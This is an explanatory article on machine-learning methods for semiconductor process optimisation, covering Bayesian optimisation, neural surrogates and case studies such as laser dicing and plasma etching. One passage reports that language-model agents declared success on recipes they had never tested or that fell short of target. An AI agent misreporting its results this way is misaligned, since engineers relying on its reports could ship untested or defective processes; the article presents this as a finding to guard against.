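# Machine learning for process optimisation in semiconductor and materials manufacturing: where it adds value and where it fails safety-relevant checks

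## How fabrication processes are run, and what learned models do in them

Semiconductor fabrication makes electronic circuits on wafers, which are thin discs of silicon or another crystal. A fabrication plant, or fab, builds the circuits layer by layer, with machines that add material, print a pattern, remove material and measure the outcome. Process optimisation means searching for machine settings that give the right outcome on every wafer at an acceptable cost. Engineers have long done this by experiment, experience and physical theory. Machine learning adds models fitted to data from earlier wafers or from simulations. Chip makers and producers of other advanced materials use these models to propose settings, replace slow calculations, estimate measurements that nobody has taken and adjust machines while they run.

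The length of the fabrication process is one reason for the interest in machine learning. *DML–LLM Hybrid Architecture for Fault Detection and Diagnosis in Sensor-Rich Industrial Systems* gives 200 to 500 steps for a lot (a batch of 25 wafers) in older generations of chip technology, and 1,000 to 2,000 in the newest. Small error rates compound over that many steps. If each of 1,000 steps independently spoiled one chip in a thousand, only about 37 per cent of the chips would survive.

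### One wafer, four machines

To make narrow trenches in a layer of silicon dioxide, an insulator, a manufacturer first deposits the layer on a wafer. A machine feeds gases into a deposition chamber and applies radio-frequency power, which turns the gases into a plasma, a mixture of electrons, ions and reactive fragments. The fragments react on the wafer and leave a solid film. In the next step, lithography, a machine coats the film with photoresist, a light-sensitive layer, and shines light through a mask that carries the trench pattern. A liquid developer then washes away the exposed resist and uncovers the oxide where the trenches will go.

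The wafer now enters an etch chamber, where a second plasma removes the uncovered oxide while the remaining resist protects the rest. The etch has to stop at the right depth. The wafer may then go to metrology, the physical measurement of the product, where an optical instrument or an electron microscope checks the depth and width of the trenches. Then the cycle starts again with another film. *An Introduction to Plasma and Feature Scale Modeling in the Semiconductor Industry* (Rauf, 2025) shows a typical sequence of plasma steps, with deposition, etching, deposition of another material, and another etch. Errors in one step carry over to the next. If the film is 105 nanometres thick, an etch that removes exactly 100 will leave oxide at the bottom of the trench.

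### Recipes, process windows and two sets of limits

A recipe is the full set of machine settings for one process step. For a plasma etch, it includes pressure, power, gas flows, wafer temperature and time. The process window is the range of settings, or of process states, within which the product meets its requirements. Because settings interact, the window rarely has a simple shape. For example, a pressure that works at low power may fail at high power. Engineers prefer a recipe well inside the window because no machine holds its settings exactly.

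Engineers monitor each process step using two easily confused kinds of limit. Specification limits come from the customer or the design, while control limits come from the process's own data (*Work with Control Limits*, a 2021 help page for JMP statistical software). Control limits usually lie three standard deviations either side of the process mean. A point outside them suggests that the process has changed, whether or not the part still meets its specification.

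A worked example in NIST's *What is Process Capability?*, part of a handbook from the US standards institute, makes the difference concrete. The specification limits are 8 and 20, and the process has a standard deviation of 2. One common index compares the width of the specification with the natural spread of the process:

C_p = (upper limit − lower limit) / 6σ = (20 − 8) / 12 = 1.0

The index ignores where the process mean lies between the specification limits. In the example, the mean is 16, while the midpoint is 14. A stricter index, C_pk, divides the distance from the mean to the nearer specification limit by 3σ, which gives (20 − 16) / 6, or 0.67. If output is normally distributed, about 2.3 per cent of parts from this off-centre process fall outside specification, compared with 0.27 per cent if it were centred. The process's control limits are 10 and 22, so a reading of 21 is within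 them but above the specification limit of 20. A short trial can easily miss this problem, because twelve test parts from the off-centre process would all pass about three times in four. Judging a model's recommended recipe on a handful of good wafers carries the same risk.

Control limits also produce false alarms. A stable process crosses three-sigma limits by chance about 0.27 per cent of the time. In *Beyond the Statistics*, Schaeffers (2026) mentions a semiconductor customer that continuously monitors 60,000 characteristics. At that rate, one new point on every chart would produce about 160 false alarms. The American and German car industry associations published a manual in July 2026 that lets companies choose wider or narrower limits. Schaeffers, whose company sells charting software, recommends fixed limits for safety characteristics, because continually recalculated limits can follow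 a slow drift and hide it.

### Scarce data and slow physics

One etch experiment costs more than a thousand dollars in wafer, machine time and microscopy, according to *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development* by Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues (2023). Engineers at their company, the equipment maker Lam Research, and elsewhere therefore test on the order of a hundred recipes out of potentially many trillions. Twelve settings with ten levels each give a trillion combinations. Crystal growth has a similar problem, since a single experiment may take hours, according to *AI and the future of epitaxy* by Bastiman and Lorente (2026), who sell software for crystal-growth machines.

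Measured outcomes are scarce in fabs, even though the machines can generate hundreds of gigabytes of records per lot. Fabs usually measure only a sample of wafers (*Streaming Virtual Metrology via Lightweight Adaptation under Temporal Distribution Shifts*, 2026). Production records are also limited because a successful line runs the same recipe repeatedly, so even a million wafers processed at one pressure provide almost no information about any other pressure.

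Physical models could fill the gap if engineers could run them quickly. Rauf, who leads plasma modelling at the equipment maker Applied Materials, describes a range of methods. Global models average over the whole chamber, so they run fast and can include detailed chemistry. One such model of an oxide etch has 132 reactions in the gas and 85 at the surface. Fluid models, the most widely used in industry, calculate how densities, energy and electric fields vary from place to place. Kinetic models follow large numbers of simulated particles and are usually slow. One kinetic study he cites used time steps of 4 picoseconds, so simulating a microsecond of plasma takes 250,000 steps.

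Even physics simulations of intermediate detail are too slow for an engineer who wants to compare thousands of recipes, or for a controller that must respond before the next wafer arrives. In *AI4Plasma I*, Zou, Liao and colleagues (2026) needed an average of 3.8 processor-core hours for each two-dimensional fluid simulation of an argon plasma, a far simpler gas than most production recipes use. Two hundred such runs take about 760 core-hours, excluding failed attempts. Other fluid models take days. A slower simulation is not necessarily correct, either. Rauf describes a titanium nitride deposition model that matched experiment only after its developers assumed that nitrogen sticks to the surface differently at low and high gas flows.

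### The four jobs of learned models

Learned models in fabrication choose the next recipe, replace a simulator, predict a measurement or steer a machine. These four jobs differ in who or what acts on the model's output, and so in how many chances there are to catch an error.

A model can use the results so far to propose the next recipe, picking the experiment most likely to be useful. The usual method is Bayesian optimisation, which weighs the predicted result of each candidate against the uncertainty of the prediction. An engineer normally receives the proposal and either rejects it or runs it on a test wafer. In an automated laboratory, the equipment may run it directly.

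A surrogate is a learned model that quickly approximates an experiment or a slow physics calculation. Another program often queries it, and may do so thousands of times to search for a good design. The search has no physical effect until someone runs the chosen recipe or orders the chosen lithography mask. But a search of that size is also very effective at finding designs whose performance the surrogate overestimates.

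Virtual metrology predicts a measurement, such as film thickness or etch depth, from machine sensor data. An engineer may use the prediction to decide which wafers to physically measure. It may also feed run-to-run control, in which software adjusts the recipe between wafers or batches based on earlier results. The same model can serve both uses, but in run-to-run control a wrong prediction directly changes how the next wafer or batch is processed.

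Using a model to control a machine during a step leaves the least time for review. The model's output sets a valve, a power supply or a stopping time, and the machine acts on it before a person could object, so any protection has to be in place beforehand.

Researchers were applying neural networks to plasma etching by 1992. Himmel and May (1993) reported in *Advantages of plasma etch modeling using neural networks over statistical techniques* that neural networks were more accurate than statistical models and needed fewer experiments. Rietman (1993) tested a network in *Active Neural Network Control of Wafer Attributes in a Plasma Etch Process* that used the light from the plasma to compute when to stop the etch. Rietman and Lory (1993) trained another network on factory records in *Use of neural networks in modeling semiconductor manufacturing processes*. For a single recipe, chip technology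 and machine, it achieved a correlation of 0.68, compared with 0.45 for a statistical model.

### Validated range and distribution shift

The validated range matters as much as the correlation. It consists of the inputs and operating conditions for which someone has measured the model's error and accepted it. Outside that range, the model still returns a number that looks no different from a reliable one.

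A small invented example shows how this goes wrong. Suppose the etch rate of a film first rises with pressure, because more reactive gas reaches the wafer, and then falls, because the ions lose energy in collisions. The true rate, in nanometres per minute, is 12p − 0.1p², where p is the pressure in millitorr. An engineer who does not know this formula etches three wafers, at 10, 20 and 30 millitorr, and measures rates of 110, 200 and 270. The best-fitting straight line is 33.3 + 8p. The rates measured on two more wafers, at 15 and 25 millitorr, are within 3 per cent of the line. The model has passed a fair test, and its validated range is 10 to 30 millitorr on that machine and film.

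| Pressure (millitorr) | True rate (nm/min) | Model's prediction (nm/min) |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 158 | 153 |
| 25 | 238 | 233 |
| 60 | 360 | 513 |
| 100 | 200 | 833 |

An optimiser using the line to find the fastest etch at pressures up to 100 millitorr would choose 100 millitorr. The line predicts a rate of 833 nanometres per minute there, but the actual rate is 200. The etch is actually fastest at 60 millitorr. A more flexible curve might have done better, but with ordinary measurement scatter, the five wafers could not have shown which curve to trust.

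The optimiser has caused a distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. A shift can also happen when no setting changes. If a replaced chamber part lowers the etch rate by 15 per cent, the line is wrong even at 20 millitorr, which is in the middle of the training data. A validated range therefore has to specify the machine, the material and the state of the equipment as well as the settings. Engineers call this kind of shift drift when it develops over time.

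Zou and colleagues clearly state the range their surrogates cover, which is voltages of 100 to 200, pressures of 0.5 to 2 torr and frequencies of 6.78 to 54.24 megahertz. They tested the interior of this range separately from its edges, and ran no tests outside it. One type of network needed 100 two-dimensional training simulations to bring its average error down to 1 per cent in the interior, and 800 to reach the same error near the edges. They measured error against simulations, so a fab would still have to check the predictions against its own chamber.

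### Three kinds of consequence

The consequences of a wrong prediction depend on where the prediction is used. Most often the result is scrapped product, which is expensive but harms nobody. A film comes out too thick or a trench too shallow, metrology or electrical testing detects the error, and the fab discards or reworks the wafers. If a controller acts on a bad prediction for a whole lot before the next real measurement, the fab may lose all 25 wafers.

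Latent defects are more serious. EE World describes them as flaws whose size or location does not stop a chip working at first. The chip passes its electrical test and goes into a car, where heat, humidity or vibration can activate the fault. The final test cannot rule this out because it examines a chip's present quality, not its reliability in later use (Rathert, 2020, *The reliability challenge with automotive semiconductors*). A car may contain thousands of chips, and Semiconductor Engineering's *How To Catch “Disappearing” Latent Defects* reports that carmakers have begun to demand failure rates in parts per billion instead of parts per million. The same concern applies to medical devices. A learned model can contribute to these failures if a fab relies on its prediction and skips a physical measurement that would have exposed the flaw.

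Direct harm comes from the process itself. Fabs use toxic gases, pyrophoric gases such as silane, which can ignite on contact with air, strong acids, powerful lasers and very hot furnaces. Geissert's *Diffusion and Deposition Furnaces* lists hydrogen explosions and electric shock among the furnace hazards. The US workplace safety regulator, OSHA, warns that a fab's hazards may change completely every few years as its processes change, so an old hazard assessment may not cover a new recipe. In October 2026 an explosion during a gas delivery at Intel's plant in Kiryat Gat, Israel, killed two workers and seriously injured a third. According to Tom's Hardware's *Two killed, one seriously hurt in explosion at Intel’s chip plant*, the fire involved nitrogen trifluoride, a toxic gas used to clean process chambers, and police suspected a faulty gas cylinder. The explosion has no known connection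 with a learned model.

A test is a safety-relevant check if failing it could mean injury, equipment damage or an unsafe part in a user's hands. Most documented failures of learned models in this industry are less serious and result in scrapped product. One reason is that dangerous equipment has interlocks, devices that block an unsafe action whatever setting an optimiser selects. Another may be that hidden defects are hard to trace. A ruined lot shows up within days, but when a chip fails in a car years later, investigators seldom trace the failure to one wrong prediction.

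## Bayesian optimisation of process recipes

Bayesian optimisation chooses which recipe to test next when every test is expensive. An engineer first decides which settings may vary, within what bounds, and how to score a result. The search starts from a few recipes, which the engineer can spread across the allowed ranges or take from a database of earlier processes. Once someone has run these and measured the wafers, a statistical model uses the results to predict the score of every untested recipe, with an uncertainty for each prediction. An acquisition function combines the prediction and uncertainty into a single number that estimates how useful it would be to test each recipe. The recipe with the highest number is run on the next wafer, and the model is updated with the new measurement. This cycle repeats until a recipe meets the target or the budget runs out.

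### Predicting an untested recipe

The statistical model is usually a Gaussian process, which starts from the assumption that similar recipes give similar results. A function called the kernel, k(x, x′), sets how closely the results of two recipes x and x′ should agree. It is large for nearly identical recipes and close to zero for very different ones. Leeftink, Doll and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Discovery of Laser Dicing Processes with Bayesian Optimization for Semiconductor Manufacturing*, give the standard formulas for the mean and variance of the prediction after n tests:

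μₙ(x) = μ₀(x) + k(x)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ (y − m)

σₙ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ k(x)

Here μ₀ is the prediction before any test, y lists the measured results, and m lists the values of μ₀ for the tested recipes. The vector k(x) holds the kernel values between the new recipe and each tested one, and the matrix K holds those between the tested recipes. The variance of the measurement noise is σ², and I is the identity matrix. The first formula corrects the initial prediction by a weighted sum of its errors on the tested recipes. The second starts with the initial uncertainty and subtracts the amount the tests removed.

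Suppose an engineer expects an etch rate of 200 nanometres per minute, with a standard deviation of 80, and then measures 270 on one wafer with negligible noise. For a similar recipe, whose etch rate has a correlation of 0.9 with that of the tested recipe, the prediction rises to 200 + 0.9 × 70 = 263 and the standard deviation falls to 80 × √(1 − 0.9²) = 34.9. For a very different recipe, with a correlation of 0.1, the prediction is 207 and the standard deviation is still 79.6. A Gaussian process like this one returns to the initial guess, with a wide uncertainty, far from its data, whereas the straight line in the earlier pressure example kept rising.

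The model's uncertainty estimate is only as good as its kernel. The variance formula does not include the measured results y, so for a given kernel the uncertainty depends on which recipes were tested and not on their results. Software normally tunes the kernel to the same few results. If the tuned kernel assumes too smooth a response, the model will make wrong predictions with low estimated uncertainty.

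### Choosing the next test

A common acquisition function is the upper confidence bound:

α(x) = μₙ(x) + √β σₙ(x)

The upper confidence bound adds a bonus for uncertainty to the predicted result, and the engineer sets the size of the bonus through β. In the example, with √β = 1, the similar recipe scores 298 and the different one 287, so the next wafer tests the similar recipe. With √β = 2, the scores are 333 and 366, so the next wafer tests the different recipe, where the prediction is less certain. When a low value is better, as with roughness, the search tests the recipe that minimises the lower confidence bound, μₙ(x) − √β σₙ(x).

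A recipe usually has to satisfy limits as well as score highly. Constrained Thompson sampling deals with both by drawing random functions from the model. Each draw is one complete response that fits the data so far. Draws agree closely near the tested recipes and differ widely elsewhere. The next recipe is

xₙ₊₁ = the x in F that maximises u(f̃(x)), subject to c̃(x) ≤ 0

where f̃ is a draw from the model of the results and u is the score. The function c̃ is a draw from a second model, which predicts how far a recipe exceeds each limit. F is the set of recipes that the known limits of the machine allow. In words, the software imagines one plausible version of the process, discards every recipe that would break a limit in that version, and tests the best of the rest.

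The learned limits therefore guide the search but do not rule out any recipe. If the model's best estimate puts a recipe one standard deviation over a limit, the recipe will still fall within the limit in about 16 per cent of draws. That risk is reasonable when a breach would only crack a test piece. Where a breach could hurt someone, the search needs methods with safety guarantees or a limit set outside the model.

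### The Lam Research etching game

Kanarik and colleagues compared such searches with engineers by turning process development into a game. Players had to develop a recipe for a simulated plasma etch of a deep, narrow hole in silicon dioxide. They chose 11 settings and received a picture of the hole's cross-section and six measurements, all of which had to meet the target. Each recipe cost a notional $1,000, and each batch of recipes another $1,000. Only about one of 35,000 random recipes met the target.

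Six process engineers with doctorates played, three with more than seven years' experience and three with less than one. The best, a senior engineer, reached the target for $105,000. Junior engineers spent about twice as much as senior ones for the same progress. The engineers changed only one or two settings at a time in 95 per cent of their recipes. They made quick progress at first, then struggled to get all six measurements right together.

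The team then ran three versions of Bayesian optimisation 100 times each, starting from 32 random recipes. Only 13 of the 300 runs beat the best engineer's cost, and 11 of those came from the version with a Gaussian process and a lower confidence bound. The team stopped the other runs at $105,000, except one, which met the target at $739,000.

The algorithms were at a cost disadvantage because they tested one recipe per batch, at $2,000 each, while engineers typically tested four per batch, at $1,250 each. The algorithms also did not use the pictures. Their main handicap, though, was that they started with no knowledge of plasmas and spent their budget exploring a huge space of possible recipes.

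In a second experiment, the algorithms took over from the best engineer at one of five points, A to E. They received the engineer's results up to that point and narrower search ranges the engineer had chosen. At A, the earliest point, the Gaussian process version beat the engineer's solo cost in only 42 per cent of runs. At C, its median total cost was $52,000, including the engineer's share. Handing over later raised the cost again. *Big data, little data, and virtual twins* (Gottscho, 2024) gives a success rate of 99 per cent at the best point.

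A graph of cost against the amount of data the engineer supplies is therefore V-shaped. On the left side, each extra result from the engineer reduces the algorithm's costs by more than the result itself costs. On the right side, the engineer is fine-tuning, and each result still costs full price but adds little. In practice, the bottom of the V is hard to find in advance. Kanarik and colleagues located it by replaying the handover hundreds of times on a simulator, and they expect it to move with process noise, drift, tolerances, batch size and costs.

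The narrower ranges explain part of the improvement. Random guessing within them would have beaten the engineer's cost about 13 per cent of the time, compared with less than 0.2 per cent in the full space. To make the comparison fair, the team also excluded the variation in incoming wafers, instruments and machines that complicates real development. The dollar figures from the game are therefore not estimates of development costs in a real fab.

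### Giving the search prior knowledge

The algorithms of 2023 lacked the engineer's knowledge, and much of the later work tries to supply it. One approach builds known physical trends into the model. In *Physics-Informed Bayesian Optimization Framework for Etching Rate and Surface Roughness Co-optimization*, Hu, Li and colleagues assumed that the etch rate of silicon rises with pressure times power, and that roughness rises with pressure divided by power. They used a Gaussian process to model only the deviations from these trends. In eight simulated runs, the etch rate was between 59 and 94 nanometres per minute and the roughness between 5.3 and 11.4 nanometres. The ninth run used settings outside the range of the first eight and met both targets, with an etch rate of 99 nanometres per minute and a roughness of 4.3 nanometres.

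This is only one success, with two settings, and Hu and colleagues did not run ordinary Bayesian optimisation for comparison. Building a trend into the model also helps only where the trend holds. In the previous section's invented example, the etch rate falls once pressure passes 60 millitorr, so a model that assumed a steady rise would send the search the wrong way.

A model trained in advance can also supply the knowledge. In *Few-Shot Test-Time Optimization Without Retraining for Semiconductor Recipe Generation and Beyond*, Gu, Ying and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to imitate an etching process and a second, smaller network to work backwards from a desired result to a recipe. In simulated tests, this method reached its etch targets in five iterations, fewer than either Bayesian optimisation or human experts needed. Those five iterations do not include the data used to train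 the first network. Gottscho mentions an etch network that needed 240,533 simulations, which cost $30,000. The same number of real wafers at $1,000 each would cost about $240 million.

Language models are a cheaper source of this knowledge because they have been trained on much of the published literature. In *Synthesizing like a chemist* (2026), a language model summarises what is known about making a material, then proposes ranges and starting recipes for five film-processing settings. Bayesian optimisation then takes over. With the same number of samples, this gave better trade-offs between the objectives than a standard, evenly spread set of starting recipes. *Real-to-Sim Calibration of Bosch Etching Simulators with Few-Shot XSEM Data* (2026) takes a similar approach to calibrating a simulator of deep silicon etching, with a language model suggesting changes until the statistical surrogate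 has enough data to be reliable. In both papers, the language model does the early work that the engineer did in the Lam game.

*LABO* (2026) combines a language model's predictions with real experiments, so measurements can correct poor predictions. It finds better candidates than ordinary Bayesian optimisation when the predictions are useful, and equally good ones when they are not.

Whether a language model should replace Bayesian optimisation altogether depends on the problem. MacKnight and Regio (2025), in *Pre-trained knowledge elevates large language models beyond traditional chemical reaction optimizers*, compared the two on six chemistry datasets where every choice was between distinct categories. The language models matched or beat Bayesian optimisation on the five datasets with a single objective, but did worse on the one with several objectives. MacKnight and Regio recommend Bayesian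 optimisation for problems with several objectives, continuous settings or unfamiliar chemistry. Pressure, power and temperature are continuous, and most etches have several targets, so this advice favours Bayesian optimisation for most plasma recipes. Published datasets are also weaker tests of language models, which may have seen the answers in training. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) checks for this in stages, first replacing chemical names with generic labels and then hiding the chemistry completely.

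Yanguas-Gil (2026), in *Performance of AI agents based on reasoning language models*, used language models alone to control a simulated atomic layer deposition process, which grows a film by exposing a surface to two gases in turn. Each gas should stop reacting once the surface is full, so longer doses add nothing. The agents, built on OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, had to find doses just long enough to fill the surface. They usually needed 10 to 15 experiments, about as many as a human expert. Half of the final recipes came within 2 per cent of full growth. An earlier Gaussian process search needed almost ten times as many experiments, although it also tuned the pauses between doses.

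The agents' own reports of success were less dependable. They declared success in all but one of the main runs, yet when GPT-5 started from very short doses, its recipes for one slow process averaged only 86 per cent of full growth. The agent had never tested three of the final recipes in one set of ten runs, and four in another set.

The agents also often missed a process that had no plateau. When Yanguas-Gil added a background reaction that kept the film growing, o3 recognised the problem in three of ten runs at the lowest level of this reaction, and in six and five of ten at two higher levels. It tended to find the problem in runs where it tried long doses. The agents' written reasoning was generally sound, but they had collected too narrow a range of data. Newer models have since replaced o3 and GPT-5. Requiring every final recipe to be run before approval, along with a few compulsory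 long doses, would catch both faults whatever the model.

### Laser dicing on an industrial machine

Leeftink and colleagues moved from simulation to a real machine, the LASER1205, which cuts finished wafers into separate chips, or dies. Four of the seven authors work for the machine's maker. The laser cuts shallow trenches in the top layers, then cuts through the wafer, then remelts the edges to repair damage. The three passes have 11 adjustable settings in total, including laser power, focus and the distance between pulses. An engineer normally takes two to four weeks to adapt them to a new product.

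The team knew five limits of the machine in advance, and the method, called BOLD, discards any candidate that breaks one before sampling from the model. These limits therefore worked from the first cut. BOLD had to learn the limits on cracks, incomplete separation and chipouts (damage to the top layer beside the cut) from test cuts, because they depend on how the laser affects the material. These learned limits became useful only after repeated failures. On bare silicon, the search frequently broke them during its first 25 or so iterations.

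In the first stage of measurement, a technician inspected the cuts under a microscope, which is quick. Strength tests began only when the search had narrowed to a small region, because they are slow and destroy at least ten dies for each side of the wafer. On bare silicon, throughput at the final setting was 3.77 wafers an hour, against a required 2.5. The average back-side strength was 613 megapascals, just above the required 600. The standard deviation was 40, so if strengths are normally distributed, more than a third of individual dies would fall below 600.

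Product wafers, which carry circuit layers and backside metal, were harder, and chipouts were the main obstacle. The search ran for 117 iterations in the first stage and 57 in the second, using four wafers over about three weeks. An engineer would use two or three wafers in a similar time. The search saved skilled labour because a technician could run all of it, although experts had still chosen how much weight the score gave to speed, strength and cut quality.

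The team then compared seven settings. "Database" is a stock recipe, and "Database + Expert" is an engineer's refinement of it. "BOLD" is the best acceptable setting found during the search. BOLD-A, BOLD-B and BOLD-C are the final model's recommendations under the original weights, weights that favour strength and weights that favour speed, respectively. "BOLD + Expert" is an engineer's refinement of BOLD-A.

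| Setting | Wafers per hour | Front strength (MPa) | Back strength (MPa) | Chipouts (%) | Front cracks (%) | Corner cracks (%) | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database | 3.70 | 496 | 397 | 50 | 33 | 0 | No |
| Database + Expert | 3.01 | 443 | 419 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| BOLD | 2.81 | 496 | 394 | 2 | 4 | 0 | Yes |
| BOLD-A | 3.25 | 475 | 424 | 10 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| BOLD-B | 2.78 | 435 | 409 | 5 | 8 | 0 | Yes |
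| BOLD-C | 3.34 | 488 | 396 | 5 | 0 | 16 | No |
| BOLD + Expert | 4.03 | 444 | 388 | 5 | 0 | 0 | Yes |

The best setting from the search itself was 7 per cent slower than the expert's. BOLD-A was 8 per cent faster than the expert's, at 3.25 wafers an hour against 3.01, but had more chipouts. In their introduction, Leeftink and colleagues credit the discovered processes with a 34 per cent gain in speed, but that figure is for BOLD + Expert, which is BOLD-A after an engineer refined it. The refinement alone made BOLD-A 24 per cent faster. No engineer refined the original expert setting further, so the study cannot show how much of the gain came from the better starting point.

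The evidence that strength did not suffer is also mostly weak. The team compared average strengths using Bayes factors, which measure how much better one hypothesis explains the data than another. All six comparisons favoured equal strength, but only one passed the usual threshold for moderate evidence. In the weakest comparison, the data were only 1.4 times as likely if the averages were equal as if they differed.

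Averages can also hide weak dies. Back-side strength had a standard deviation of 59 megapascals for BOLD + Expert, compared with 21 for the original expert setting. A die two standard deviations below average would break at 270 megapascals with the faster setting and at 377 with the slower one. Each setting was tested on only one validation wafer, so the 15 strength tests per side (10 for BOLD) do not measure how strength varies between wafers.

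### Why BOLD-C failed

BOLD-C is the clearest warning in the study. The team had fitted a separate model to each property, so it could change the weights in the score and find a new best setting without cutting another wafer. For BOLD-C, it raised the weight on speed from 0.3 to 0.78. The resulting setting processed 3.34 wafers an hour, only 3 per cent more than BOLD-A. Speed can be calculated directly from the laser settings, but there is no such formula for cracking. When the team tried BOLD-C on a fresh wafer, it produced corner cracks at a rate of 16 per cent and failed the product requirements.

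The cut looked clean in the team's photograph, and the problem showed only in the crack count. A cracked die that still works could become a latent defect.

Leeftink and colleagues had recognised that new weights might lead to settings unlike any in the data. Chipouts had also been far more common than other defects during the search, so the model may have had few examples of corner cracks. Choosing the setting with the highest predicted score adds to the risk, because it favours settings whose scores the model overestimates. The team cites BOLD-C as evidence that learned limits are important for identifying failures, but this failure was found by physically testing a setting that the model had recommended.

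BOLD-B met the requirements, but its extra weight on strength did not yield stronger dies. On average, its dies were weaker than BOLD-A's on both sides, although the differences are within the scatter of the measurements. The weights are easy to change in software, but each new setting still has to be tested on its own wafers.

### Rules that a person can follow

An optimiser normally produces a recipe without an explanation, which makes the result hard to check or transfer to another machine. In *Interpretable self-driving sputtering epitaxy reveals human-usable growth rules for β-Ga2O3 films*, Wakabayashi, Ogawa and colleagues (2026) tried to recover the explanation afterwards. They used sputtering, in which a plasma knocks atoms off a target and onto a wafer, to grow films of gallium oxide, a semiconductor for high-voltage electronics. The optimiser adjusted temperature, power, argon flow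 and oxygen flow to minimise the Urbach energy, an optical measure of disorder in the crystal.

When a run produced no usable film, the software gave it the worst score recorded so far, which steered the search away from similar recipes. This is simpler than BOLD's separate models of each defect, but it discards information about what went wrong and how badly. By run 56 the search had reached 182 millielectronvolts (meV), compared with 280 meV for the best sputtered film in earlier reports.

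The team then fitted a random forest model to all 66 runs to see how each setting affected the results. Most of the variation came from the four settings acting separately, with one notable interaction between temperature and oxygen. This suggested tuning the settings one at a time and then adjusting temperature and oxygen together. However, the model explained only about 43 per cent of the variation in runs it had not seen, so this procedure needed its own test.

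Without an optimiser, a person tuning one setting at a time reached 183 meV after 58 runs. This is practically as good as the optimiser's 182, since repeating the optimiser's best recipe gave 184. Adjusting temperature and oxygen together reached 182 after 65 runs and 163 after 85. The optimiser had stopped at 66 runs, so it could not have made the same late improvement.

The automated system reached 182 meV in about 8 working days, and Wakabayashi and colleagues estimate that a person working by hand would need 22. Most of that difference comes from the machinery, which completed seven or eight runs a day instead of about three. The person also started with rules that had taken 66 automated runs to find. Nobody repeated the search by hand without the rules, so the number of runs the rules saved is unknown.

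## Neural networks in place of process simulators

To build a surrogate, engineers run a physics simulator hundreds or thousands of times and train a neural network to reproduce its results. They then search for a good recipe using the network alone. The simulator may take an hour per recipe, while the network may take less than a thousandth of a second. Most of the computation therefore happens before the search, whereas Bayesian optimisation chooses each expensive experiment carefully as the search proceeds.

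### How engineers build a surrogate

As in Bayesian optimisation, engineers first set bounds for each setting. They then choose which recipes within those bounds to simulate. A regular grid is simple, but the number of runs grows quickly with the number of settings. Filipovic, Reiter and colleagues (2024), in *Equipment-Informed Machine Learning-Assisted Feature-Scale Plasma Etching Model*, simulated a chlorine and argon plasma at every combination of six settings, with five levels for five of them and six for the other, which took 5⁵ × 6 = 18,750 runs. Latin hypercube sampling spreads a smaller number of runs evenly. For 100 runs, it divides the range of each setting into 100 slices and places one run in every slice.

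The engineers set aside some of the simulated recipes and train the network on the rest. Training adjusts the network's internal weights to reduce the average squared error:

L = (1/N) Σ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)²

Here yᵢ is the simulator's result for recipe i, ŷᵢ is the network's prediction, and N is the number of training recipes.

Engineers then test the network on the recipes they set aside. If they pick these recipes at random, most will lie between training points, so the test measures interpolation. Recipes beyond the training points require extrapolation, where errors are usually larger. Once the network passes, a search program varies the settings to find the recipe with the best predicted score. Engineers should then run the simulator on that recipe. *Simplified Swarm Optimization for Surrogate-Assisted Reliability Design* (Yeh, 2026) states that published design studies rarely include this check.

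### Two networks for one oxygen plasma

*Enhancing plasma etching efficiency via physics-based modeling and machine learning* (Boniakou, Xue and colleagues, 2026) follows all of these steps for an oxygen plasma that etches PMMA, the plastic in acrylic glass. Its simulator calculates the electric and magnetic fields in a commercial etch chamber, the particle densities, and the etch rate that results when ions and oxygen reach the wafer. The inputs are the power that sustains the plasma, the pressure, the gas feed and the bias voltage that pulls ions towards the wafer. The output is the etch rate at ten distances from the wafer's centre.

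The team ran the simulator 2,000 times, at about an hour per run. It used 60 per cent of the runs for training, 20 per cent to tune the training and 20 per cent for testing. The test recipes came from the edges of the parameter range, which makes the test harder than a random split would.

The team trained a multilayer perceptron, the standard design, with two hidden layers of 20 nodes each. They also trained a Kolmogorov–Arnold network, which learns a flexible curve for every connection between nodes, on the same data. Training took ten minutes or less. The perceptron's predictions matched the simulator with an R² of 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match.

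The search maximised profit per second, calculated as the etch rate times the value of the etched material times the share of the wafer etched evenly enough, minus the costs of power, gas and emissions. Two search algorithms took three to four minutes each, and both found the same recipe for a given network. Their agreement is good evidence that they found the highest profit possible under the network's predictions, but it doesn't show that those predictions are right.

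The best settings from both networks had the highest power, 2,000 watts, and the lowest pressure, 10 millitorr. Their bias voltages were also close, at 700 and 686 volts. But the best gas feed was 40 standard cubic centimetres per minute with the perceptron and 105 with the Kolmogorov–Arnold network. When the team ran the simulator across the range of feeds, profit fell slightly and almost steadily as the feed rose. The Kolmogorov–Arnold network's profit curve had a hump in the middle that the simulator does not produce.

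With only one network, the search would have returned a single feed and no warning. Boniakou and colleagues call this disagreement between networks a "Confidence Gap" and propose extra simulator runs in the regions where it occurs.

The disagreement was almost harmless here. The two predicted profits, 10.55 and 10.48 euros a second, differ by less than 1 per cent because at low pressure the ions do most of the etching and the gas feed hardly matters. An alarm that compares recommended settings will go off whenever very different settings give nearly the same best result, so comparing the predicted results of both recipes would be more informative.

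Models can disagree much more when data are scarce. Filipovic and colleagues fitted a Gaussian process and a neural network to data from ten conditions of a different plasma, used to etch silicon. For the same recipe, the Gaussian process predicted an oxygen flux of 44.6 and the network 103.3, in units of 10¹⁵ particles per square centimetre per second. The researchers think the Gaussian process figure is too low, but say both need testing. At least one model must be badly wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which.

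Agreement between networks is weaker evidence that a prediction is right than disagreement is that one is wrong. Kulkarni (2026), in *A physics-informed uncertainty-aware surrogate for p-n junction diodes*, trained six copies of a network, differing only in their random seeds, to imitate a simulator of diodes (components that conduct current mainly in one direction). The range spanned by the six predictions covered the error in only 47 to 73 per cent of cases, because the copies were closer to each other than to the simulator. Two different designs, as in the oxygen study, may share fewer errors than six copies of one design, but they still share the training data and any mistake in the simulator.

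### Deposition times from simulated holes

Yanguas-Gil and Elam (2025), in *Surrogate models to optimize plasma assisted atomic layer deposition*, used neural networks to shorten the search for a plasma exposure long enough to coat the whole surface. The plasma exposure is one of two in this form of atomic layer deposition. In a deep, narrow hole, reactive particles can recombine on the walls and become inactive before they reach the bottom, so the full exposure may need to be three or four times, or more than 1,000 times, as long as a first trial.

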